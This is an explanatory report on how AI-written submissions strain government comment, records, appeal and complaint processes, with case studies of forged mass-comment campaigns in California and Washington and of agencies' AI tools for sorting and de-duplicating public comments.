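# AI-written submissions and AI screening in government: comments, records requests, appeals and complaints

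## Why public bodies must deal with what people send them

Members of the public can formally comment on a proposed regulation, ask for government documents, dispute a decision about a benefit or a tax bill, or complain about how an office treated them. These are all submissions, meaning anything a member of the public sends that a public body must consider or answer.

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a phone has been able to use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to write a submission in seconds at almost no cost. Public bodies have begun to use similar software to sort and summarise submissions, and sometimes to draft replies. Their legal duties to deal with submissions mostly date from a time when each one took somebody an evening to write.

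### Four kinds of submission

US federal agencies make many of their binding rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from the public, and then issues a final rule with an explanation. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments" and requires the agency to consider what is relevant in them, but it does not explicitly require the agency to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that judges added that requirement. For decades, courts treated an agency that left important objections unanswered as not having reasoned properly. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described the duty as part of the procedure itself, saying that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments".

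Agencies have to answer only "significant" comments. The National Law Review cites a 1973 appeals court ruling that a comment must meet a threshold of materiality before an agency's failure to answer it matters. The agency must respond to the points people raise, so ten thousand copies of one letter add little to what it has to answer. But someone still has to check that they are copies, and if the agency misses an original argument among them, a court may have grounds to strike down the rule.

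Levin gives several reasons why lawyers broadly accept this burden. A written response helps a court check that the agency considered the relevant factors, explains the decision to the people who lose, and pushes officials to look harder at alternatives. Levin also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who concluded that commenting cannot give citizens an equal voice because officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. A well-argued comment used to be a fair sign of that experience but is now a much weaker one.

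A records request asks for information that a public body already holds, and almost anyone can make one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees* lists individuals, corporations and organisations as eligible, whatever their citizenship, and gives 20 working days as the usual time limit for a response. Britain's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* requires only a written request with a name, an address for correspondence and a description of the information. *Part I Access to information held by public authorities* sets the deadline at the twentieth working day after receipt, or sooner if possible.

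Answering a records request takes far more work than making one. According to FOIA Wiki, an online reference on the US Freedom of Information Act, a holding reply that promises documents later does not count as an answer. Staff must gather and review the records, tell the requester what they will release and what they will withhold and why, and explain how to appeal. A one-sentence request can therefore take days of searching to answer.

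An appeal asks an official, a tribunal or a court to look again at a decision about one person or business, such as a refused disability payment or a property valuation. The receiving body must decide that case and usually has to give reasons. Levin cites a 1985 opinion in which the US judge Richard Posner reasoned that decision-makers who must set out their findings are more likely to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing, which makes the right to a hearing meaningful. Procedures and time limits vary widely between countries and between benefits, but in all of them officials cannot easily answer appeals in bulk, because each appeal has its own facts.

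Complaints go to the body they concern, to a regulator, or to an ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about public bodies or regulated firms. The duty to investigate them is probably the loosest of the four duties. An ombudsman's rules usually let staff turn away a complaint that is outside their remit or comes too early, but staff have to read enough of it to know that.

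### How effort kept the numbers down

Few of these laws firmly limit how much people may send, and it was mostly the effort involved that kept the volume down. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes planning objections, letters to elected representatives, records requests and consultation responses as "rationed through friction", meaning that fewer people take part than might because the process looks slow or seems to need expertise. (mySociety is a British civic-technology group that runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website for making records requests in public.) *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, makes the same point from the government's side. Officials design a service around an expected level of use, and they assume that some people will give up or never find out that they qualify.

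The pattern extends beyond government. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* opens with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking new stories in 2023 because so many were written by AI. The magazine had relied on the difficulty of writing to keep submissions manageable, though its editors probably never thought of that as a policy.

Scholars of public administration use the term "administrative burden" for the difficulties people face in dealing with the state. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, providing supporting documents and responding to officials' further demands. Psychological costs are stigma, stress and the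 sense of losing control over one's affairs.

These burdens can look trivial to the official who designs the form and still keep a large share of people away. Moynihan and colleagues collected older US estimates in which nearly everyone entitled to Social Security or Medicare received it, against about two-thirds for food assistance and 30% to 60% for unemployment insurance. They attribute the gap mainly to the extra checks that programmes with eligibility tests impose. They also report that when the US tax authority sent reminders to people who appeared to qualify for a tax credit for low earners, take-up rose by 41% among those who had not claimed at first. This result bears directly on chatbots, because the reminders changed only what people knew or remembered to do, while the rules of the credit stayed the same.

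Moynihan and colleagues argue that the level of these burdens is often a deliberate political choice, and a convenient one, since few voters notice a change to a form. In their case study of the Medicaid health programme in Wisconsin, the burden on applicants shifted with the political philosophy of three successive governors. They also hold that many burdens serve a legitimate purpose, such as telling eligible applicants from ineligible ones. Budgets can come to depend on the barriers too. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ties its benefit budgets to past take-up rates. The effort of writing a letter also limited comments, requests and complaints, but there is little sign that anyone deliberately set its level.

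### What a chatbot changes

Suppose a benefits office refuses a man's claim for disability support. The letter cites a regulation by number and gives a deadline for disputing the decision. Working out what the regulation means and whether the office applied it correctly is a learning cost. If he photographs the letter, a chatbot can put it into plain language and compare the rule with what he says about his health. The compliance cost is writing the grounds for appeal, gathering medical evidence to support them and keeping track of dates. The chatbot can draft the grounds and list the documents to ask his doctor for. The psychological cost may be the largest, because he must describe his worst days to an office that has already disbelieved him, and perhaps again to the next official. A chatbot that keeps the details of the case can rewrite the account for each new form.

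Schmitz and colleagues match AI capabilities to all three costs in a similar way, and they include AI agents, systems that can browse websites, fill in forms and chase replies with little supervision. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent called OpenClaw whether the council tax band on his house was fair. It reported that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and proposed next steps. He stopped it there, but he believes it would have gone on to compare floor areas, collect old sale prices, write the appeal and submit it, for about 12 pence. His forecast is plausible because he knows the tools, but the trial showed only the first step.

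Chatbots also suggest disputes people had not thought of starting. mySociety gives a typical example: "Would you like me to draft a complaint about this?" Governments are working to reduce the same burdens. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Britain's Government Digital Service describes how it used the concept of administrative burden to think up features for its own AI agents.

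Much of this is welcome. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, present evidence that burdens are a key source of inequality as well as a consequence of it, so help that costs almost nothing could matter most to the people whom the old system put off. But the help is unreliable, and it can save a claimant effort while making more work for those who must respond. TNO describes a recent case in which a Dutch municipality and a court both spent a great deal of time refuting arguments that rested on non-existent sources, which ChatGPT had probably invented.

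### Flooding, screening and the arms race

Schmitz and colleagues, who have assembled a dataset of 84 possible cases, call the result "agentic flooding", or flooding for short. By their definition, flooding occurs when AI causes a surge in the volume or complexity of requests and the surge substantially strains the service. If more people claim what the law already gives them and the office copes, that is higher take-up, not flooding. The definition covers the ordinary chatbots that most people use as well as the autonomous software that the word "agentic" suggests.

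Flooding can be quantitative, meaning more submissions, or qualitative, meaning longer or more complex ones. An office that usually receives 100 two-page letters a week has twice as much to read if it gets 200 of them, and five times as much if it gets 100 ten-page letters instead. A weekly count of letters would not show the second increase.

The two kinds can call for different remedies. A limit of one submission per person doesn't restrict length and may encourage longer submissions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with patent applications and academic papers, argues that once an institution caps the number of submissions, applicants can improve only the content of each one, so they have a reason to add claims, pages and references. The time it takes to write used to limit this, but AI removes that limit. The paper predicts that the shift will come almost at once where the work consists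 entirely of text, and more slowly where it depends on something physical, such as a clinical trial. The argument is theoretical, but most comments, appeals and complaints consist entirely of text.

Screening means using software to sort submissions before, or instead of, a person reading them. The mildest form is de-duplication, where software groups identical or nearly identical texts and officials read one example from each group. Other tools rank submissions by urgency, summarise them, or flag those that look fraudulent or machine-written. A few reject submissions outright. The legal risk is lowest for de-duplication and highest for outright rejection. An official can still consider everything in a letter when software groups a thousand copies of it, but if software leaves an unusual argument out of a summary, the official may never learn that anyone made it.

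People often call the use of AI on both sides an arms race. Schneier on Security defines the term as "rapid, adversarial iteration to apply a common technology to opposing purposes". Here, that means each side adopts AI partly because the other has. But a council may buy a summarising tool just to save staff time, so AI on both sides is weak evidence of a race. Stronger evidence would be officials who name AI-written submissions as their reason for screening, or senders who change what they write to get past the screen. The incentive to race also varies with the procedure. mySociety finds it strongest where one person's success is another's failure, as in planning disputes, and much weaker where an answer also serves others, as when a public body releases records that anyone can then read online.

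### Three kinds of sender

People who send AI-written text can have very different claims on an official's attention. The simplest example is a person who uses a chatbot to put their own case. Schneier on Security welcomes this use because it gives more people the kind of writing help that the rich and powerful have long been able to hire. The facts and the grievance are the sender's own, and the public body owes that person the same answer as if they had written every word. It can reasonably ask for accuracy and brevity, and mySociety suggests designing intake systems to encourage both.

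In a mass comment campaign, an advocacy group, company or trade body gets many people to send comments on one proposal, often from a template. The supporters are real people who agree with the message, even if they did not write it. Officials can normally group the copies and answer the argument once. But *Public Pressure*, a study of mass participation in US rulemaking, quotes an earlier scholar's remark that an individual's own contribution can be difficult to distinguish from a group's form letter. An organiser can now use a language model to word every supporter's letter differently, so software that looks for matching text will miss the connection. mySociety warns against procedures that treat volume as a measure of strength of feeling, because volume becomes a less reliable measure as AI use spreads.

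Some campaigns use false names or file misattributed comments, which carry the name of a real person who did not write or approve them. Such campaigns are older than ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reported that contractors hired for a broadband industry campaign against net neutrality rules copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had signed up. One company took its names from a data breach. Grouping the copies does not solve this problem, because the body still has to find out whether the named people consented, usually by contacting them, which is slow. Consent is also in question in the campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules.

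In *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues (2022) treat mass submission, false attribution and automation as separate problems, even though all three occurred in the net neutrality proceeding. They concluded that such comments were not a crisis for US rulemaking at that time. The scale has changed since they published in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, but the distinction holds up well. It also shows why AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text, are of little help with these problems. A working detector would flag a disabled man's appeal if he wrote it with a language model's help, but would pass a forged comment that a contractor had typed by hand.

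## The campaign against Southern California's gas-appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, the smoggiest region in the United States. Gas furnaces and water heaters give off nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The district's staff spent nearly two years on amendments to Rule 1111, which covers furnaces, and Rule 1121, which covers water heaters.

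The final version required manufacturers to meet sales targets for zero-emission models, such as electric heat pumps, of 30% in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid fees on gas models, starting at $100 for a furnace and $50 for a water heater, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation from February 2026. Households could still have bought gas appliances, though probably at a higher price. The district expected the rules, once fully in force, to prevent 6 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a day, roughly what two gas-fired power plants release. It also estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

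Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), the region's gas utility, openly opposed the plan from early on. In a signed letter about an earlier version, *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), it objected that all new buildings would need electric heating and that residents would have to replace about 10 million appliances as they wore out.

### Twenty thousand emails

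Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to mobilise opposition by email. CiviClick is a Washington, D.C. company that sells software for mass comment campaigns and calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Much of the public information about its methods comes from Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview from August 2025 with Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger. Both men were advertising a success, so they had reason to overstate the campaign's effect.

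Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters very quickly". By the two men's account, CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its own database, explained the district's technical language in terms of household costs, and guaranteed results in advance. Partway through, district staff amended the rules and pointed out that people were commenting on the old text. Klink ordered a second round, which he said brought in three times as many emails as the first.

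Clevinger put the total at more than 20,000 messages, or about one for every 25 people approached. Real outreach could plausibly achieve that rate, so the number alone isn't evidence of forgery. But guaranteeing a result gives a contractor a reason to cut corners if real people are slow to respond. Clevinger also said that CiviClick had sent "personalized 1-to-1 messages" where most platforms push form letters, and varied wording makes it harder to identify duplicates.

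About 250 people joined the board's meeting on June 6, 2025, online or in person, and spoke on both sides. Evan George of UCLA's environmental law centre, who watched the meeting, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) that the speakers all seemed to be real people. The board rejected the rules 7–5, against its staff's recommendation. Many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. Carlos Rodriguez, a Yorba Linda city official who voted no, said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

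### Five replies from 172 people

The emails had made the district's staff suspicious. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several others came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither detail proves forgery, since a careless template could explain the misplaced thanks and an advocacy platform may send emails on behalf of its users.

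The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three said they had no knowledge of them. The district said this was too little evidence for a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

The small sample supports the district's caution. Three denials out of five is 60%, but the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Five randomly chosen people would produce three or more denials about one time in 40 if 15% of the comments were misattributed, and three or fewer about as rarely if 95% were. For 20,000 messages, that interval means between about 3,000 and 19,000 misattributed comments.

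Even that range assumes that the five people who replied were typical, and they may well not have been. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to answer than someone who sent an email and forgot about it, which would inflate the share of denials. People who had clicked a button months earlier and no longer remembered it would also inflate the share. But invented people cannot reply, and neither can real people listed with a wrong email address, which would lower the share. If the five answers are true but nothing is known about the other 167 people, the share of misattributed comments among the 172 could be anything from under 2% to almost 99%.

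The district would have needed roughly 100 replies to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. At the same response rate, it would have had to contact more than 3,000 people, and the bias would have remained. Phone calls to a smaller random sample would probably have worked better.

The check does show that the district received comments in the names of at least three people who say they knew nothing about them. More may come forward through *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, an anonymous website where people can search the comments on the two rules for their own names. The website can't produce a reliable rate either, because the people who search it are not a random sample.

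### AI, money and votes

Public records and the district's staff confirm that the 20,000 messages came through CiviClick. Whether a language model wrote any of them is much less certain, although many headlines call them AI-generated. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick's website advertises AI help with writing custom letters, but Clevinger has since told the newspaper and Takemura that the firm did not use those tools in this campaign.

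Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Clevinger's earlier boast about personalised messages gives some reason to doubt the denial, but ordinary software can also personalise a letter by combining a name, a town and selected stock paragraphs. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district reviewed the emails' language patterns and metadata and found them suspicious, but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them. CiviClick's logs would be better evidence, but they are not public.

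Nobody has said publicly who paid for the campaign. Clevinger credited Klink with raising the money, and Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about the funders or the cost. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. That is a reason to ask whether SoCalGas contributed, but it is weak evidence that it did, because the firm has more than 100 clients and Klink also runs his own business.

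It is also hard to say whether the emails changed the result. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, because a typical agenda item draws only a handful of comments. Klink said in the sponsored interview that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". When the newspaper asked him months later, he called the campaign part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. Many board members are local politicians, who would have noticed that opposition even without the emails.

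In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, a federal prosecutor in California appointed by President Trump, also warned the board that his office would sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Board members had reason to take the warning seriously, because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings.

Any of these pressures could have affected the outcome, because one changed vote would have produced a tie and two would have reversed the result. The emails probably helped the opponents, at least by making a no vote easier to justify for members who already leaned that way, but no direct evidence shows that they changed a vote. The legal duty to answer significant comments gives little protection against mass emails, because an elected official may still take 20,000 of them as a sign of what voters want, however few arguments they contain.

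### Speak4 and the calls for an investigation

CiviClick faces a similar allegation in North Carolina. E&E News reported in 2025 that two county commissioners there replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents named as senders had not sent them.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the campaign used a different platform, Speak4, which also advertises AI features. The Common Sense Coalition used it to email board members of the Bay Area's air district about pollution rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66, backs the coalition, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). The emails called for studies of the rules' social and economic effects, which the law already required the district to do.

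The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least 10 had been sent without the consent of the people named on them. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." The evidence of misattribution is firmer here than in Southern California, because the 10 confirmed cases are a minimum of about 12% of a known set of emails, however many of the other senders the reporters reached. The evidence about AI is no better, since Takemura says the comments in such cases "may or may not have been AI-generated".

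In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles County district attorney for an investigation (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate AI*, 2026). After the Chronicle's report, advocates asked Bonta and three Bay Area district attorneys to investigate the Speak4 emails too. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* reports that 22 state and local elected officials then signed a letter about both campaigns. They wanted to know who had funded the campaigns, whose identities had been used without consent and whether anyone had broken California law.

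Takemura found that no formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, and none of these offices appears to have announced one since, though prosecutors can make inquiries without announcing them. In a formal investigation, prosecutors could compel CiviClick and Speak4 to hand over their logs, which neither the air districts nor reporters have been able to obtain.

### The sign-ins against Washington's income tax

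Washington State's legislature had a related problem in February 2026, while considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Before a committee hearing, anyone can use an online form to register as "pro" or "con" without testifying, and the legislature publishes the totals. By the opponents' count, more than 60,000 people signed in against the bill for its Senate hearing and more than 100,000 for its House hearing. Republicans cited the numbers as proof that the public rejected the tax.

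Some entries were plainly not made by the people they named. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that one "con" entry was in the name of Victoria Hunt, a senator sponsoring the bill. At 4:32 a.m., someone also entered the name of a union leader who supported the tax.

Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax, counted 15,573 duplicate names for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing in its press release *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations*. The group acknowledged that some might simply be common names, and it had confirmed only a little over 100 impersonations. News reports and commentary have sometimes cited the release's count as 37,000 false entries, a description the release does not support.

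Official statements were vaguer. April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, told the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reported. Berg told FOX 13 Seattle that staff had done "a quick control f", the keyboard shortcut for a text search, after nearly 200 people complained. In Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), she referred to "potentially tens of thousands of instances of fraudulent or duplicate data" and said the House's chief clerk was investigating.

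Counting duplicates is a poor way to measure fraud because it includes supporters who sign in twice by mistake and misses stolen names entered only once. Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn’t Support the Narrative* (2026), a blogger's analysis of 123,289 sign-in records, found suspicious overnight entries on both sides. With those removed, roughly 90,000 different names remained against the bill and 9,100 in favour.

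Some of the blogger's statistical tests are weak. In one, the blogger treats it as suspicious that most overnight names never appeared in the daytime, but that would be expected if most people sign in only once. The count of different names is more useful because it rules out duplicates as the explanation for the lopsided total, though it doesn't prove that 90,000 real people signed in.

Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, describes the Washington campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system. The public evidence that it used AI is thin. Advocates pointed to names entered within seconds of each other, which suggests automation, but a script could fill in names and tick "con" without a language model. The bill became law anyway. In July opponents turned in more than 500,000 signatures for a repeal initiative (*WA income tax foes file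 signatures to get repeal measure on ballot*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026), so the opposition was clearly large, however many of the sign-ins were false.

### Changes to the comment process

Nastri told the air district's board in March 2026 that staff were considering a "more aggressive" way to verify the comments, along with a secure portal for future ones. By June the district was also considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine, but had not announced a decision. A state bill, SB 1159, would make clear that AI systems do not count as members of the public. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written.

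These measures address different problems. GeekWire's *Group alleges fake sign-ins used to pad apparent opposition* notes that Washington's form already had a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated entries. Someone still signed in a senator against her own bill. A person can pass such a test and then type in somebody else's name. A filter for AI-written text would not have caught that entry either, and if Clevinger's denial is true, the filter should have let all 20,000 of CiviClick's emails through. A portal that asked each named person for confirmation before accepting a comment would come closer to addressing the problem the district found, provided the sender could not also supply a false email address.

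## Comments on US federal rules and the software that sorts them

Officials who write federal rules do not stand for election, unlike many of the board members who rejected Southern California's appliance rules, and the law does not ask them to count supporters. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters. The size of a campaign therefore creates little legal risk for a federal agency, much less than an overlooked argument, which can lead a court to block a whole rule.

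That happened in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). EPA had written a plan to cut ozone-forming pollution from power plants and factories in 23 states whose emissions drift into other states. It based the limits on which pollution controls were cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, lower courts had paused the plan in 12 of the 23 states. EPA had said the plan would still apply to the remaining states. Five justices thought EPA had probably failed to explain why the same limits would still make sense for a smaller group, and they suspended the plan while the litigation continued.

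The other four justices doubted that any commenter had raised this objection clearly enough, and they saw signs in EPA's documents that the limits did not depend on the number of states. The ruling, made under the Clean Air Act's own procedures, was interim, so it did not settle whether the plan was lawful. The justices' disagreement about whether a comment made a particular point suggests how hard it is for an official or a program to find such points among thousands of letters.

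Differently worded comments take longer to process because someone has to search them for distinct arguments. If 10,000 letters make the same argument in different words, the agency's answer can be as short as it would be for 10,000 copies, but someone has to read each letter to learn that it contains nothing else. At three minutes a letter, that takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. Reading a random sample would save most of those hours but would be likely to miss a rare argument. If only one of the 10,000 letters raises a point that could defeat the rule, a sample of 500 has a 5% chance of including it.

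### The net neutrality docket

The largest test of this system came in 2017, before ChatGPT. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The docket, the public file for the proposal, held almost 22 million comments when the comment period closed. The Pew Research Center found that the text of only about 6% of them was unique.

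New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The broadband industry's campaign against the rules accounted for about 8.5 million of them. One college student who supported the rules used software to file more than 7 million under invented names.

Some senders had already found a way around simple text matching. The data scientist Jeff Kao identified about 1.3 million comments that a program seemed to have assembled by choosing a synonym for each phrase in a fixed template. Few matched word for word, but Kao found them by grouping texts with similar meanings. Their ideas always appeared in the same order, which a language model can also change.

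In the court challenge to the repeal, a few detailed comments from emergency services and county officials had more legal effect than millions of form letters. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent three issues back to the FCC. One was public safety. Local governments and others had raised it in their comments, and the court found that the FCC had not properly addressed it.

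### From inbox to published answer

Most comments arrive through Regulations.gov, a website that federal agencies share, though many agencies also accept them by email and post. According to EPA's description of the comment form, commenters must pass a CAPTCHA but can remain anonymous, and even those who give a name don't have to give an email address. Staff therefore often have no way to ask a named person whether the comment is theirs.

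The next step is de-duplication, which groups identical and nearly identical texts. When EPA finds a mass mail campaign among individual submissions, it posts one representative letter and the number received.

Staff or contractors then sort what remains by topic. Cadmus, a consultancy that processes comments for EPA, describes downloading the comments, converting them to a standard format and assigning topic codes. A letter may need several codes, because a commenter can dispute the cost estimate in one paragraph and question the agency's legal authority in the next. Specialists read the passages under each code, decide which points are significant, and draft answers. The agency publishes the answers with the final rule, either in the rule's introduction or in a separate document.

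Cadmus has added AI to the sorting stage as a second reader. A person and a model independently assign topic codes to each comment. Cadmus sends the comment to another person if the codes differ, and does no further review of the coding if they match. The design is fairly cautious because a person still reads every comment. It works well for catching careless mistakes, since the person and the model rarely make the same one. It is less likely to catch the miscoding of a new argument, because none of the existing codes fit and both may choose the same closest one.

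### One letter, copied and reworded

This example shows where de-duplication fails. Suppose an agency proposes to require new safety equipment on farms, and a campaign gives its supporters this letter: "Please withdraw this rule because small farms cannot afford the new equipment."

A common way to detect copied letters is to cut each text into overlapping three-word sequences. A 12-word letter that begins "please withdraw this rule" has ten sequences, starting with "please withdraw this" and "withdraw this rule". To compare two letters, the software divides the number of sequences they share by the number of different sequences in the two letters together. It might treat any pair that scores at least 80% as copies.

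One supporter sends the letter unchanged, and another adds "in Iowa" at the end. A third asks a language model to reword it and sends: "Growers with little land would go bankrupt buying these machines, so drop the proposal."

| Letter compared with the original | Shared sequences | Different sequences in total | Score | Grouped as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 10 | 10 | 100% | Yes |
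| With "in Iowa" added | 10 | 12 | 83% | Yes |
| Reworded by a model | 0 | 22 | 0% | No |

The reworded letter makes the same argument, but the only word it shares with the original is "the". Lowering the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to match letters with a score of zero would group every letter in the docket together. If 10,000 supporters each ask for their own rewording, the software will report close to 10,000 unique comments.

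Text matching can also make the opposite mistake, which is legally riskier, and treat a comment with new content as a copy. Suppose the campaign's letter runs to 300 words, and one farmer adds a ten-word sentence of her own: "The cheapest model does not fit tractors built before 1990." Her letter shares 298 of 308 sequences with the original, a score of 97%, so the software groups it with the copies. Her sentence may well be a significant objection, but staff will probably never see it if they read only one sample from the group. Software can reduce this risk by highlighting the differences within a group, as long as someone reads them.

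Newer tools compare meanings. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have no words in common. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advertises AI agents that can recognise the same argument even when a campaign varies its wording. AWS sells these services, but the claim is plausible, and such a tool would probably put the bankrupt growers in the same group as the original letter.

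The software might also add to a group a letter saying that the agency's cost estimate for small farms left out installation. That letter covers the same subject in similar terms but makes a different legal point, because it identifies an error in the agency's analysis. A stricter setting leaves staff with more rewordings to read, while a looser one hides more separate objections inside large groups.

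### Two large dockets at the tax agency

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) handles such comments. Most tax rules attract few comments. For GAO's *Tax Regulations* (July 2026), auditors picked ten proposed rules at random and found that eight had received fewer than 100 comments each. IRS officials named two others that had drawn far more. A 2023 proposal on reporting sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments on Regulations.gov, and one on a tax credit for clean hydrogen has 29,989.

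The two dockets grew in different ways. For the hydrogen rule, interest groups gave their members templates. For the digital asset rule, some commenters reported using AI. Officials told GAO that this had increased both the number of comments and the work of handling them, because AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point. Other commenters complained that their own concerns would be harder to hear because people had "spammed" the agency with AI text.

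GAO confirmed that some commenters had disclosed using AI, but it did not estimate how many had used it, and IRS officials said they had no way to identify AI-written comments. The study is good evidence that AI-written comments reached the IRS and made duplicates harder to find, but weaker evidence of how many of the 44,821 comments were submitted because of AI, since cryptocurrency owners had strong reasons of their own to object.

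The IRS also coped. Officials said that the volume had not substantially changed the timetable for either rule and that they had enough staff at the time. This is at most a borderline case of flooding, because it put so little strain on the agency. If each of the 44,821 comments had needed three minutes of reading, one person would have needed more than a year of full-time work to read them all. A team can absorb that for an occasional rule but not for every rule.

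The IRS has duplicate-finding software that it bought to manage documents in lawsuits. The software helped staff group and categorise the digital asset comments. But officials have used it on only about five proposed rules, all of which they expected to face challenges in court. Even then, they sometimes find manual review more efficient, because uploading the comments and setting up accounts takes time.

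GAO found that the IRS's handbook for writing regulations did not discuss mass campaigns or AI, and that officials had no threshold for deciding when they had received mass comments. It recommended a policy covering both. The Treasury, the IRS's parent department, disagreed, saying that its existing guidelines reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately non-prescriptive. GAO answered that the handbook contained no specific guidance on the subject, and still lists the recommendation as open. The Treasury did finish both rules without such a policy, but its experience helps only while the experienced people stay, and a procedure for grouping comments would take little effort to write.

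In the same study, GAO had a language model summarise the public's suggestions for the IRS's 2025–2026 work plan. The model produced five themes, and GAO noted that a different approach might find others. Missing a theme would have done little harm there, because GAO was only checking whether the plan reflected the public's interests. The risk is much greater when an agency finishing a rule misses an objection.

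### Tools at the CDC, the Department of Transportation and elsewhere

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built its own tool, starting in July 2023 with comments on a change to its foreign quarantine regulation. According to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an inventory entry from the CDC's parent department, HHS, the team first used older methods to group the comments by topic and measure their sentiment, then used generative AI to judge each comment's stance. A classifier trained on one rule might not work on the next, because the arguments change, but a general-purpose model can be used on both. In August, Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the CDC was using the tool to label commenters as supportive, opposed or neutral.

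The inventory entry gives no accuracy figure and lists documentation of the evaluation data as "missing or not available". Even perfect accuracy would be of limited legal use, because the agency has to answer arguments and a label of "opposed" doesn't show why a commenter objects. Knowing that 70% of commenters oppose a rule may still help officials brief their political superiors.

Lee, citing the Department of Transportation's published plans, writes that the department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* lists an "Enterprise AI Public Comment Processing Analyzer" that would categorise and synthesise large volumes of feedback for staff to review. The document gives no accuracy figure and does not make clear whether the analyzer is already running.

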